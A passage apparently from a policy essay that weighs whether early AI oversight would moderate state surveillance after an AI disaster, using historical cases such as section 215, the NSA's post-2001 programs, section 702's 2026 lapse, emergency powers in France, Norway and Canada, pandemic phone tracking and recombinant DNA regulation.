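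Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, is the most relevant provision here. Since 1998, Congress had let the FBI ask the surveillance court for records from transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and car rental firms, if it gave specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the FBI seek anything from anyone, including a library's lending records, and the FBI only had to specify that the records were for an authorized investigation.

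A critic of AI oversight could fairly cite this as scope creep. Congress granted a narrow power with a real safeguard when there was no crisis, then amended the law to remove the safeguard when one came. But the government didn't need the narrow law to expand surveillance, because it began collecting far more records that same month without relying on any such statute.

### The secret program outside the 1978 Act

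In the days after the attacks, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Hayden replied that it could do nothing more within its existing authority. When officials asked what he might do with more authority, he compiled information on what would be useful and technologically feasible.

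This became the basis of a secret order that Bush issued in October 2001. The order allowed the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without a warrant when it had a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The NSA could also collect metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

Hayden started from what his agency's technology could do, so draft bills would have been little help in predicting this part of the response. After an AI disaster, officials might similarly start from what AI companies already store about their users. H would then depend partly on how long companies keep chats, which modest oversight like SB 53 does not regulate.

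Each order for the program expired after about 45 days, and each renewal included a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. The Inspectors General reported that CIA analysts, who at first did not know the purpose of their work, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat to support that finding. The director's chief of staff added a paragraph stating that terrorists were able to attack the United States again and intended to do so. CIA lawyers checked whether the memo made a compelling case for renewal, and if it did not, they asked the analysts for more information about threats. Intelligence staff came to call the documents "scary memos". No director ever withheld a signature, and Bush renewed the program roughly forty times.

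Few lawyers examined the program. John Yoo, an official in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the first opinion directly supporting it in November 2001, after it had begun. Even Yoo's supervisor did not know about the program. Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not address the 1978 Act's 15-day wartime exception, though that exception suggests that Congress meant the Act to apply in wars.

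The 1978 Act did help one official discover the secret NSA program, since the document that alerted him would not have existed without the Act's requirement to apply for warrants. TheBlaze's *Classified report reveals how a government lawyer discovered a secret NSA surveillance* (2015) recounts how James Baker, the Justice Department's top intelligence lawyer, noticed "strange, unattributed" language in an ordinary warrant application. He tracked down the source of the language and told the surveillance court's chief judge about the program.

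Other Justice Department lawyers began to review the program in 2003 and concluded that parts of it lacked an adequate legal basis. In March 2004 Bush renewed it without the department's approval. Senior officials, including FBI director Robert Mueller, considered resigning, and within a week Bush agreed to stop collecting internet metadata in bulk.

The pause lasted four months, until Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the surveillance court approved the internet collection in July 2004 under rules written for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. She added restrictions, including limits on which communications channels the NSA could use. But the court, which Congress had created to judge individual warrants, was now approving a program that covered many people who were not suspected of anything.

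In December 2005, The New York Times revealed the interception of calls and emails. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Attorney General announced in January 2007 that this surveillance would continue only with the court's approval. The last presidential order expired that February, more than five years after the first.

### How section 215 came to cover nearly every call

The Times had not discovered that telephone companies were also giving the NSA their customers' calling records. But its story worried the companies, and reporters at USA Today were investigating. The government therefore looked for a legal basis for a court order compelling the companies to cooperate, and it chose section 215.

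Congress was then debating the renewal of section 215. In March 2006 it added a safeguard, which required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an FBI investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the public debate included no mention of the plan to use the section for bulk collection. In May 2006, the government told the surveillance court that all the records were relevant because its analysis worked only with data in bulk. Judge Malcolm Howard agreed in a ten-page order without a written opinion. The court published no explanation of its reasoning until August 2013, after the government had relied for seven years on the relevance requirement, which Congress had added as a limit, to justify bulk collection.

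The program worked in four steps:

1. Each day, certain telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their new calling records, which listed the numbers, time and duration of each call.
2. The NSA kept the records for five years.
3. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism.
4. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the first one, every number in contact with those, and so on for three "hops".

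If each telephone had contact with 100 others and none of the contacts overlapped, a search from one number would return 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third and last. The program kept the older idea of individual suspicion but applied it only to searches, after the government had collected everyone's records.

Even the limits on searches failed for several years. The NSA had built an automatic "alert list" under the presidential orders and kept using it after the court's rules took effect. The agency used the list to check incoming calling records for telephone numbers that interested analysts. In January 2009 it held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the suspicion test.

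### What the Oversight Board found

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the telephone program through the press in June 2013. The following January, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the program had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. The Board could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him anyway.

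The records did give investigators extra leads about people they already suspected, and they sometimes saved time by showing that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States. The Board thought the leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work. It questioned whether Americans should accept the collection of all their calling records for help in cases that posed no threat to the country.

It also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons:

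- The records had no connection to a specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Calling records from the entire country could be "relevant" only if the word had no limit.
- The companies had to supply new records every day, while the law covered records they already had.
- The law let the FBI obtain records, but the NSA was collecting them.

Two of the five members disagreed with the legal conclusion. The majority also rejected the argument that Congress had endorsed the program by twice postponing section 215's expiry date, partly because accepting it would shield secret interpretations of a law from public accountability.

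The Board saw no evidence that officials were using the records to harass or blackmail anyone, and it attributed the violations to the program's complexity and vast scope. The clearest difference from the abuses the Church Committee had uncovered is that the NSA apparently did not intend to disrupt lawful politics, though it was collecting information on far more people than the agencies had in the 1960s. The Board still considered the harm serious, because people who fear that the government has a list of their calls may stop contacting journalists or advocacy groups.

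The Board's own history shows how weak oversight can be in practice. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended such a body in 2004. Congress first placed one inside the White House and then made it an independent agency in 2007. The new Board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, which was more than half the time between the first section 215 order and Snowden's disclosures.

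### How far the powers shrank

The Patriot Act set 16 sections to expire on December 31, 2005. The Department of Justice wanted to make all of them permanent. Both chambers of Congress voted to make most of the sections permanent but to set new expiry dates for roving wiretaps and section 215, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act*. The final 2006 law made 14 permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* had noted that expiry might change little in some cases, because permanent provisions had already replaced temporary ones.

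Congress postponed section 215's expiry several more times, eventually to June 1, 2015. By then the public knew how the government was using it. EPIC reported that Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, introduced a bill to extend it until 2020. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorize bulk collection. The section lapsed on June 1, and President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day.

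That law ended bulk collection under section 215 from late November 2015. The telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request those within two hops of a specific number. The law also let the court hear from outside experts, much as the Board had recommended, and required the government to review the court's important opinions for release. The NSA abandoned the new system in 2019, after receiving records it had no right to collect.

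Section 215 expired for good on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate passed different bills to revive it, but President Donald Trump threatened a veto before they could agree. The law on business records went back to its 1998 wording, although investigations already under way could continue under the broader version.

The overall record is mixed:

| Measure | Began | What happened next | Position in late November 2026 |
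| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrantless interception of international communications | October 2001 | Moved under court approval in 2007 | Continues in a different form under section 702 |
| Bulk internet metadata | October 2001 | Stopped in March 2004 and resumed under a court order in July | Ended after the NSA chose not to renew it |
| Bulk telephone records | October 2001 | Moved under court orders in May 2006 | Ended in 2015 |
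| Section 215's broad records power | October 2001 | Renewed repeatedly | Expired in 2020 |
| Fourteen other temporary Patriot Act sections | October 2001 | Made permanent in 2006 | No expiry date |

Higgs's ratchet describes some of these measures well, but not section 215, which returned to its starting point after more than 18 years. Expiry dates seem to have mattered most when the public knew what would end or continue. One program easily survived a renewal debate in 2006, when it was secret, but its defenders lost in 2015, when they had to win a public vote by a deadline.

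### Section 702 and the expiry of June 2026

The longest-lasting successor to the 2001 program is section 702, which Congress added to the 1978 Act in July 2008. It lets the government, with help from American companies, collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the rules each year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government can also collect messages between Americans and those targets, and the FBI can search for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

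The 2008 law went further than the secret orders in one respect. Bush had acknowledged intercepting communications when one party appeared to have links to al-Qaeda. Section 702 covers any foreigner whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad, as long as a significant purpose of the surveillance is to collect foreign intelligence. The government reported about 89,000 targets in 2013 and about 246,000 in 2022. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal runs until April 20, 2026.

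That date came during a dispute over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. After the House rejected a five-year renewal, both chambers agreed to a ten-day extension (Nextgov, *Senate passes 10-day FISA extension after House revolt sinks long-term deal*, 2026). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that included heavier criminal penalties for abuse and required written explanations for searches involving Americans (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate did not take up that bill in time, and on April 30 Congress passed a 45-day extension instead (Michigan Public, 2026). To secure it, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had promised Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, the release of a secret court opinion (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension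 after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026).

On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 then expired for the first time. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) says Democratic support collapsed because Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. If so, distrust of the person holding the power contributed more to the lapse than 18 years of argument about the power itself.

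The surveillance did not stop when the statute expired. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that collection may continue, and companies must still comply, until the court's annual approval ends. Sledge gives that date as March 17, 2027. The expiry therefore gave opponents more bargaining power but would not protect anyone's messages for at least nine months.

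Supporters of the program have been trying to renew it before the new Congress arrives in January. Baratta (2026) reported in November, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, that one plan is to attach it to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, wants to act quickly because he expects "a very different 702" next year. Wyden and other privacy advocates want to use the delay to obtain a warrant requirement.

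### What the 1978 Act achieved after the attacks

The evidence is overwhelming that the government bypassed its own oversight for the first few years after the attacks. Within weeks, President George W. Bush authorized surveillance outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which had been law for 23 years. Officials briefed key members of Congress and the surveillance court's presiding judge, but the program continued. An AI oversight law would be just as easy to ignore if the next government claimed that the constitution allowed it to and few people knew what it was doing.

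The evidence that the 1978 Act softened the response is weaker. The Patriot Act amended the 1978 system but kept its surveillance court, which attached real conditions to the programs it approved. Hayden reportedly told his staff to do exactly what the president had authorized and "not one photon or electron more". The rules and habits the 1978 Act created may also partly explain the absence of the kind of political spying that the Church Committee found. But none of this shows how the government would have behaved without the 1978 Act, and a less scrupulous NSA director could have run the same program very differently.

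The Act's contribution to later correction is easier to trace. A warrant application made under the Act alerted Baker, and the Act gave Justice Department lawyers a standard for judging the secret program. In January 2009, an NSA briefing helped Justice Department officials confirm the alert list's improper searches. The government then reported the problem to the court created by the Act, and some changes to the program followed. But public correction depended heavily on leaks. The New York Times story led to court review of the telephone program, and Congress took up the program because of Snowden's disclosures. The bulk collection of telephone records lasted 14 years.

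Legal oversight may have meant that the telephone program was run more carefully, but it may also have kept the program going for another nine years. Once the surveillance court had approved the program, the companies had to cooperate and the government had a firmer legal position. Without that approval, the companies' fears might have ended the program in 2006.

The case strongly supports premise 2 of the prevention argument when a disaster is large enough, though the refusals of the 1990s show that harsher surveillance does not always follow. It does not support premise 4. The 1978 Act reduced surveillance in ordinary years, so it was worth having for privacy even if it did not soften the response to an attack. AI rules that are themselves somewhat intrusive may not have that advantage.

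This history partly supports the objection that modest oversight can grow into harsher surveillance. Congress created a limited power to obtain records in 1998 and broadened it in 2001, and it became the legal basis for bulk collection in 2006. But an attack prompted the 2001 expansion, and the government was already collecting telephone records before it tried to justify doing so under section 215. The statute seems to have helped the government continue the program more than it helped start it.

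People can also blame a disaster on existing limits on surveillance. Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that if his program had existed before the attacks, it would almost certainly have identified and located two of the hijackers. His claim can't be tested, and he was defending his own program, but it illustrates how a privacy rule can look like a cause of death after an attack. After an AI catastrophe, people might make the same complaint about a law that regulated developers but left users' conversations private.

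A single case cannot show what effect the 1978 Act had, because 2001 was unusual in other ways, including the scale of the killing, a foreign enemy and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks. The attacks were also a poor test of industry oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration did regulate airlines and airport screening, but its rules allowed passengers to carry small knives. Congress responded by putting the federal government in charge of airport screening, but the NSA also collected the telephone records of people who had never flown.

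## Emergency powers compared across countries

Countries had different laws in place when their crises came, so comparing them may show what a single case cannot. Most of the research concerns states of emergency, in which a government formally declares a crisis and takes powers it normally lacks. Like the American case, this research is mainly evidence about H, the intrusion that follows a disaster.

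### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019). They measured decline using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects assessments from thousands of country experts. In 54 cases, a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A second version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. Both versions covered the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate seems to be sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis.

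These percentages are relative. If a democracy's chance of eroding in a given year were 2%, an increase of 75% would raise it to 3.5%. But in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney reported that 86% of the declines that began under an emergency ended in the collapse of the democracy. Their main example was Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government then jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

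The study has two weaknesses as evidence for the prevention argument. First, it measures the health of democracy rather than surveillance, and a country can hold fair elections while its intelligence agencies collect telephone records in bulk, as the United States did. Second, governments inclined to abuse power may also be more likely to declare emergencies, so any link between emergencies and democratic decline may not be causal.

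An invented example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who want to escape constitutional limits. Each of those 20 has a 30% chance of eroding, whether or not it declares an emergency, and each of the other 80 has a 5% chance. Ten of the first group and eight of the second declare emergencies. About 19% of those 18 countries would then erode, compared with 8% of the rest. Emergencies would appear to more than double the risk even though they had no effect.

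Lührmann and Rooney recognized that emergencies may be both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline, and compared them to a fever, which can make a sick patient worse. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary's democracy began to decline rapidly in 2010 under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, five years before his government declared a migration crisis. Some leaders can also rule by decree with little need to declare an emergency. The institute describes how India's government has combined formal emergency powers with streams of presidential orders that amount to undeclared rule by decree.

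One way to reduce the problem is to look at crises that governments do not cause. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, separated emergencies by the reason for declaring them. Emergencies declared because of armed conflict or mass protest preceded declines in democratic institutions, those declared after terrorist attacks had no detectable effect, and those declared after natural disasters preceded improvements in nearly every aspect of democracy. This suggests that much of the danger comes from the political conflict behind a declaration. The question is not settled, because IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* reports that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, particularly when they strike repeatedly and the state is weak. It attributes this to emergency measures that governments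 find hard to reverse.

### What the wording of a constitution changes

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency clauses, which vary in who may declare an emergency and what powers the declaration grants. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied whether these differences matter.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and government repression generally rose substantially once one began. This supports premise 2 of the prevention argument, that governments answer disasters with intrusive powers. But governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, apparently because they expected voters to dislike them, which fits poorly with the theory that a frightened public demands a crackdown. Countries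 already under a state of emergency also suffered more attacks. This may mean that emergency powers don't prevent attacks, or that governments declare emergencies when they expect more violence.

*Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) provides the clearest evidence on how constitutional wording affects the use of emergency powers. Governments declared more emergencies where the constitution made it politically easy to do so, and repression was more likely to increase after terrorism where the constitution gave the government more discretion. Most of these governments were autocratic, so the finding may not apply to France or California, though the wording made a difference even to rulers who face few other constraints.

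Bjørnskov and Voigt found much weaker effects in two other papers. *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?* (2021) tested whether constitutional protection limited the loss of press freedom after terrorist attacks, and found that neither explicit guarantees for the media nor indirect ones, such as an independent judiciary, did so. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025) examined counterterrorism laws and concluded that the attacks themselves, rather than legislation or constitutional constraints, drive what governments do. These findings count against the second half of premise 3, which holds that early oversight makes the response milder.

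All these results are limited because countries choose their own constitutions. In a separate analysis of how emergency clauses arise, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries with higher incomes and stronger veto institutions (bodies that can block a government's decisions) gave governments more discretion in emergencies, as did countries that had recently had a coup. Broad powers may therefore look harmless in rich countries because other institutions keep them in check, and the same clause could do more damage in a less stable country that copied it.

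In the first wave of Covid-19 alone, 99 governments declared emergencies, which provided many more cases to study. Pandemics are like natural disasters in that governments do not choose when they start. In the decades before Covid-19, governments whose constitutions made it easy to declare an emergency did so more often after natural disasters, but not in response to political turmoil. In disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. One possible reason is that governments used the disaster as a pretext to extend their power.

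### France and Norway after mass killings

On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. That night, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. *The State of Emergency, Part 2*, from Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, places that law in a longer history that includes France's measures against anarchists in the 1890s. The emergency allowed police to search homes without a judge's approval and the interior minister to confine people to their homes. A week after the attacks, the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the emergency and widen some of its powers.

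Police carried out more than 4,000 searches under France's state of emergency, most of them in the first few months. Officials also used emergency powers against people with no link to terrorism. They confined about two dozen climate activists to their homes during the Paris climate summit in December 2015, and in 2016 they barred hundreds of people from protests, mostly against a new labor law.

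France's parliament extended the emergency six times. President Emmanuel Macron ended it on November 1, 2017, but only after a new law had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones. Searches now required a judge's approval, and the police carried out fewer than a hundred in the first year. The new powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

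France therefore fits Higgs's ratchet well, since the powers shrank but did not return to their earlier level. Studies that count declared emergencies would miss this, because by that measure France returned to normal in November 2017. They would also miss an intelligence law of July 2015, which followed the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo but involved no emergency. That law let agencies run algorithms over communications metadata to look for signs of terrorism. The power was experimental and due to expire, but Parliament postponed the expiry date twice and then made the power permanent in 2021. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a legal essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of a repressive state apparatus and by corroding politics. It considers emergency powers a less likely route, and the French case supports that view.

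Norway, by contrast, declared no state of emergency after July 22, 2011, when Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and shot dead 69 more at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg promised more democracy and more openness, and an ordinary court tried Breivik in public. Three months before the attacks, parliament had narrowly approved a law requiring telecom companies to store their customers' communications data. Even after the attacks, the government kept postponing the law, and it never took effect.

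A Norwegian commission of inquiry reported in 2012 that the authorities had failed to carry out security measures they had already planned. For example, they had decided to close the street where the bomb later exploded but had not done so. Such a finding gives legislators less reason to add powers. Norway did add some, but slowly. It made preparing a terrorist attack alone a crime in 2013, and in 2016 it let the police hack into suspects' devices in serious cases.

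Norway's constitution has no general emergency clause, which may explain its restraint, but two cases are too few to separate this explanation from others. Norway's attacker was a single man whom the police arrested within hours. France faced a network that still had members at large, and another attacker killed 86 people in Nice eight months later. Norwegians also have unusually high trust in their government.

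### Canada's stricter law and its first test

Canada is the best case for studying safeguards because it replaced a very broad emergency law with a narrow one before it next used emergency powers. Under the old War Measures Act, a cabinet proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that an emergency existed. The government invoked the Act in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants, and most were never charged.

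The Emergencies Act of 1988 was a response to criticism of those arrests. As the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) explained, the cabinet must now satisfy several conditions before it declares a public order emergency:

- It must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to national security, as the intelligence service's own statute defines one.
- The situation must be so serious that no other Canadian law can deal with it effectively.
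- The cabinet must consult the affected provinces first.

The government must explain its reasons to Parliament within seven sitting days of declaring an emergency, and Parliament votes on the declaration. A parliamentary committee and a public inquiry then review what the government did.

No government used the Act until February 14, 2022. Truckers and other opponents of Covid-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks, and similar protests had closed border crossings. Justin Trudeau's government banned assemblies likely to breach the peace and ordered banks, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to check whether any customer was taking part in the banned assemblies, directly or indirectly. They had to freeze that customer's accounts and report them to the police or the intelligence service. The police gave the banks information on about 57 people and organizations, and the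 banks froze about 257 accounts.

This order resembles a chat-scanning duty that a government might impose after an AI disaster. In both cases, the government makes private companies search customer records they already hold.

The conditions in the 1988 Act did not stop the cabinet from declaring an emergency. The head of the national police had written that officers had not yet exhausted their existing tools, but the ministers' advisory group did not hear her view when it met the day before the declaration. The intelligence service never assessed the protests as a threat under its own statute. The police cleared several of the border blockades without using the new powers. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* argues that the situation in Ottawa was a local failure of policing.

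But the government revoked the emergency on February 23, after only nine days, while the Senate was still considering it. The special powers of 1970 lasted more than six months in one form or another. The two crises are hard to compare directly, because the separatists in 1970 had murdered the minister they kidnapped. Still, the coming votes and reviews plausibly encouraged the government to stop early. In April 2022 the government made one part of the financial measures permanent by requiring crowdfunding platforms to follow the ordinary rules on reporting suspicious transactions.

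The public inquiry found in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, ruling that the declaration was unreasonable and that parts of the measures violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld both findings on January 16, 2026. Lawfare called Canada a notable exception to a trend in the Americas toward governing by emergency decree.

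That latest ruling on the substance may not be the last. The government said in written arguments that the courts had judged the cabinet with hindsight and would hamper its response to future crises, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on October 22 to hear the case. Written submissions will continue until May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date, according to the docket, Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

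Canada's safeguards probably shortened the response, and they led to a public finding that it was unlawful, but they did not help the people whose accounts the banks froze that week.

### Courts, parliaments and phone tracking in the pandemic

In *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries during the first months of the pandemic. They found that courts reviewed emergency measures, legislatures supervised governments and often passed new laws, and regional authorities pushed back against the center. The survey tested the claim, made by many scholars, that a crisis leaves the executive almost unchecked because only it has the speed and information to act. According to the Comparative Constitutions Project's summary of the argument, several institutions acting together are likely to produce a response more limited in time than an executive acting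 alone would.

The survey shows that the checks operated, but it is weaker evidence that they reduced intrusion, since countries with active courts differ from others in many other ways. Ginsburg and Versteeg also noted that the older theories came from national security crises and may not fit a pandemic. Likewise, lessons from the pandemic may not apply to a security crisis. The virus was public knowledge and lockdowns affected everyone, so legislators and judges could see what the government was doing. An AI-assisted attack might look more like 2001, with secret intelligence and a suspected enemy.

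Phone tracking was the pandemic measure closest to the surveillance that people fear after an AI disaster. Israel's government moved fastest because its internal security service, Shin Bet, already had a secret database of phone locations for counterterrorism. In March 2020 the cabinet used emergency regulations to let Shin Bet use it to track people who had been near someone with the virus. In April the Supreme Court ruled that tracking could continue only if parliament passed a law authorizing it, which happened in July. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with contact tracers.

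Singapore built its contact-tracing system from scratch. Its TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other, and people who tested positive uploaded the record to the health authorities. Ministers had said the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when most residents had signed up, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code and had already done so in a murder case. The use of the data had expanded without any new law. After public anger, parliament restricted police use to seven types of serious crime.

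Germany, Switzerland and many other countries chose a design that gave the police almost nothing to ask for:

1. Each phone broadcasts random codes by Bluetooth and changes them every few minutes.
2. Nearby phones store the codes they receive.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the codes their own phone sent.
4. Every other phone downloads that list and checks it against the codes it has stored.

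The central server never receives a record of who met whom. A second German app, Luca, shows why this mattered. Restaurants used Luca to register their guests, and it stored the encrypted records centrally. German law barred the police from using these records, but in late 2021 police in Mainz who were investigating a death obtained the details of 21 guests through the local health office. They could not have obtained such a list from the other app, because it didn't keep one.

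| System | What ended | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel's Shin Bet tracking | General use in March 2021, and a brief revival against the Omicron variant that December | The database, for counterterrorism |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | The system, in early 2023, when officials deleted the data | Records from the murder case |
| Germany's official tracing app | Warnings to users, in 2023 | No central record of contacts |
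| Norway's first tracing app, which sent location data to a central server | Collection, in June 2020, after the data protection authority objected | Nothing; a new app kept the data on phones |

Most pandemic tracking ended, contrary to the simple ratchet theory that emergency powers outlast the emergency. The threat faded, the systems were useless without a virus to trace, and people could see them on their phones. The database of Israel's Shin Bet security service survived because it served a purpose that predated the pandemic.

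In the United States, some emergency powers shrank below their earlier level. All fifty governors used sweeping powers during the pandemic. Reason, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that at least 47 states then considered limits on those powers and more than two dozen approved them. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, considers this a shortsighted overcorrection that reversed generations of steady expansion. If he is right, an unpopular crackdown can reduce state power, though it may also lead to a worse response to the next emergency.

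### Do safeguards soften the response, or do ready powers get used?

Existing laws can either restrain a government in an emergency or give it powers to use, and the type of law seems to decide which. Governments do use the powers and tools they already have. Hollande invoked a law from the Algerian War within hours of the 2015 Paris attacks, and Israel used an existing surveillance database during the Covid-19 pandemic. States of emergency are also more common where they are easier to declare, although this finding is strongest for mostly autocratic countries and for natural disasters.

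General guarantees written in advance have a poor record. Constitutional protection for the press did not soften the response to terrorism, and Canada's carefully drafted conditions for declaring an emergency did not prevent a declaration that two courts found unlawful. Requiring governments to return to a legislature or a court worked better, at least in shortening or narrowing emergency measures. This requirement achieved less in France, where a frightened parliament kept approving extensions. The most dependable protection was technical, because governments could not seize contact records that nobody had collected.

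This evidence gives the prevention argument only limited support. SB 53 does not create the kind of ready-made power that governments have tended to use, but it also does not limit what the state may do after a disaster. Nothing in these studies suggests that the response would be milder just because an AI law already existed. Where AI companies have stored their customers' chats, a government in a crisis would find the data already searchable and only the legal authority missing, much as Israel's did in March 2020.

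## Technologies regulated before and after a disaster

Modest AI oversight restrains companies, unlike the laws in the previous two sections, which restrain governments. Early safety rules on other technologies are a closer comparison, because several were in force before a disaster. If the prevention argument is right, those rules should have prevented harsher measures afterward.

### Recombinant DNA and the bills that failed

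Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz gave up the experiment. In 1974 researchers agreed to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume them.

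Scientists at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA sorted experiments by hazard and required stronger containment for the riskier ones. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a panel of lawyers who spent the last evening warning the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation. The warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The day after the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They did not bind private companies, and they restricted experiments without requiring information about the backgrounds of the people who performed them.

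Early caution did not calm the demand for stricter laws over the next two years. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that Asilomar increased public fear. Newspapers that had ignored the subject ran scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. In *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) count 14 bills between the guidelines and the end of 1978. They think the guidelines made legislators realize that the technology was no longer theoretical. One bill proposed fines of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and another proposed fines of $50,000.

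Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission with a majority of non-biologists, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. A milder House bill would have extended the NIH safety requirements to private laboratories for two years, as Zimmerman told the subcommittee considering it (*The Recombinant DNA Act*). None of the 14 bills became law.

Maryland and New York passed state laws, and six towns and cities also regulated the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of a laboratory, and Harvard and MIT paused some of their work while a citizens' board studied the risks. The city council then passed an ordinance that Time described as only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. This is probably the best evidence that the early rules moderated later regulation, since a frightened city had a detailed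 standard to copy.

The guidelines were only one of several reasons the federal bills failed. According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, new findings had convinced many of the scientists who first raised the alarm that the work was safe, and they were lobbying against the strictest provisions. At a June 1977 conference, 137 delegates signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that year. Spivak and colleagues add that the benefits were becoming obvious. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin.

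NIH then loosened its rules. The revised guidelines, in force from January 1979, exempted many experiments and allowed for the rules to end eventually. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, they also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. This history counts against the no-stopping-point objection, because supporters of a second, harsher control tried hard to get it and failed, and NIH then relaxed the first.

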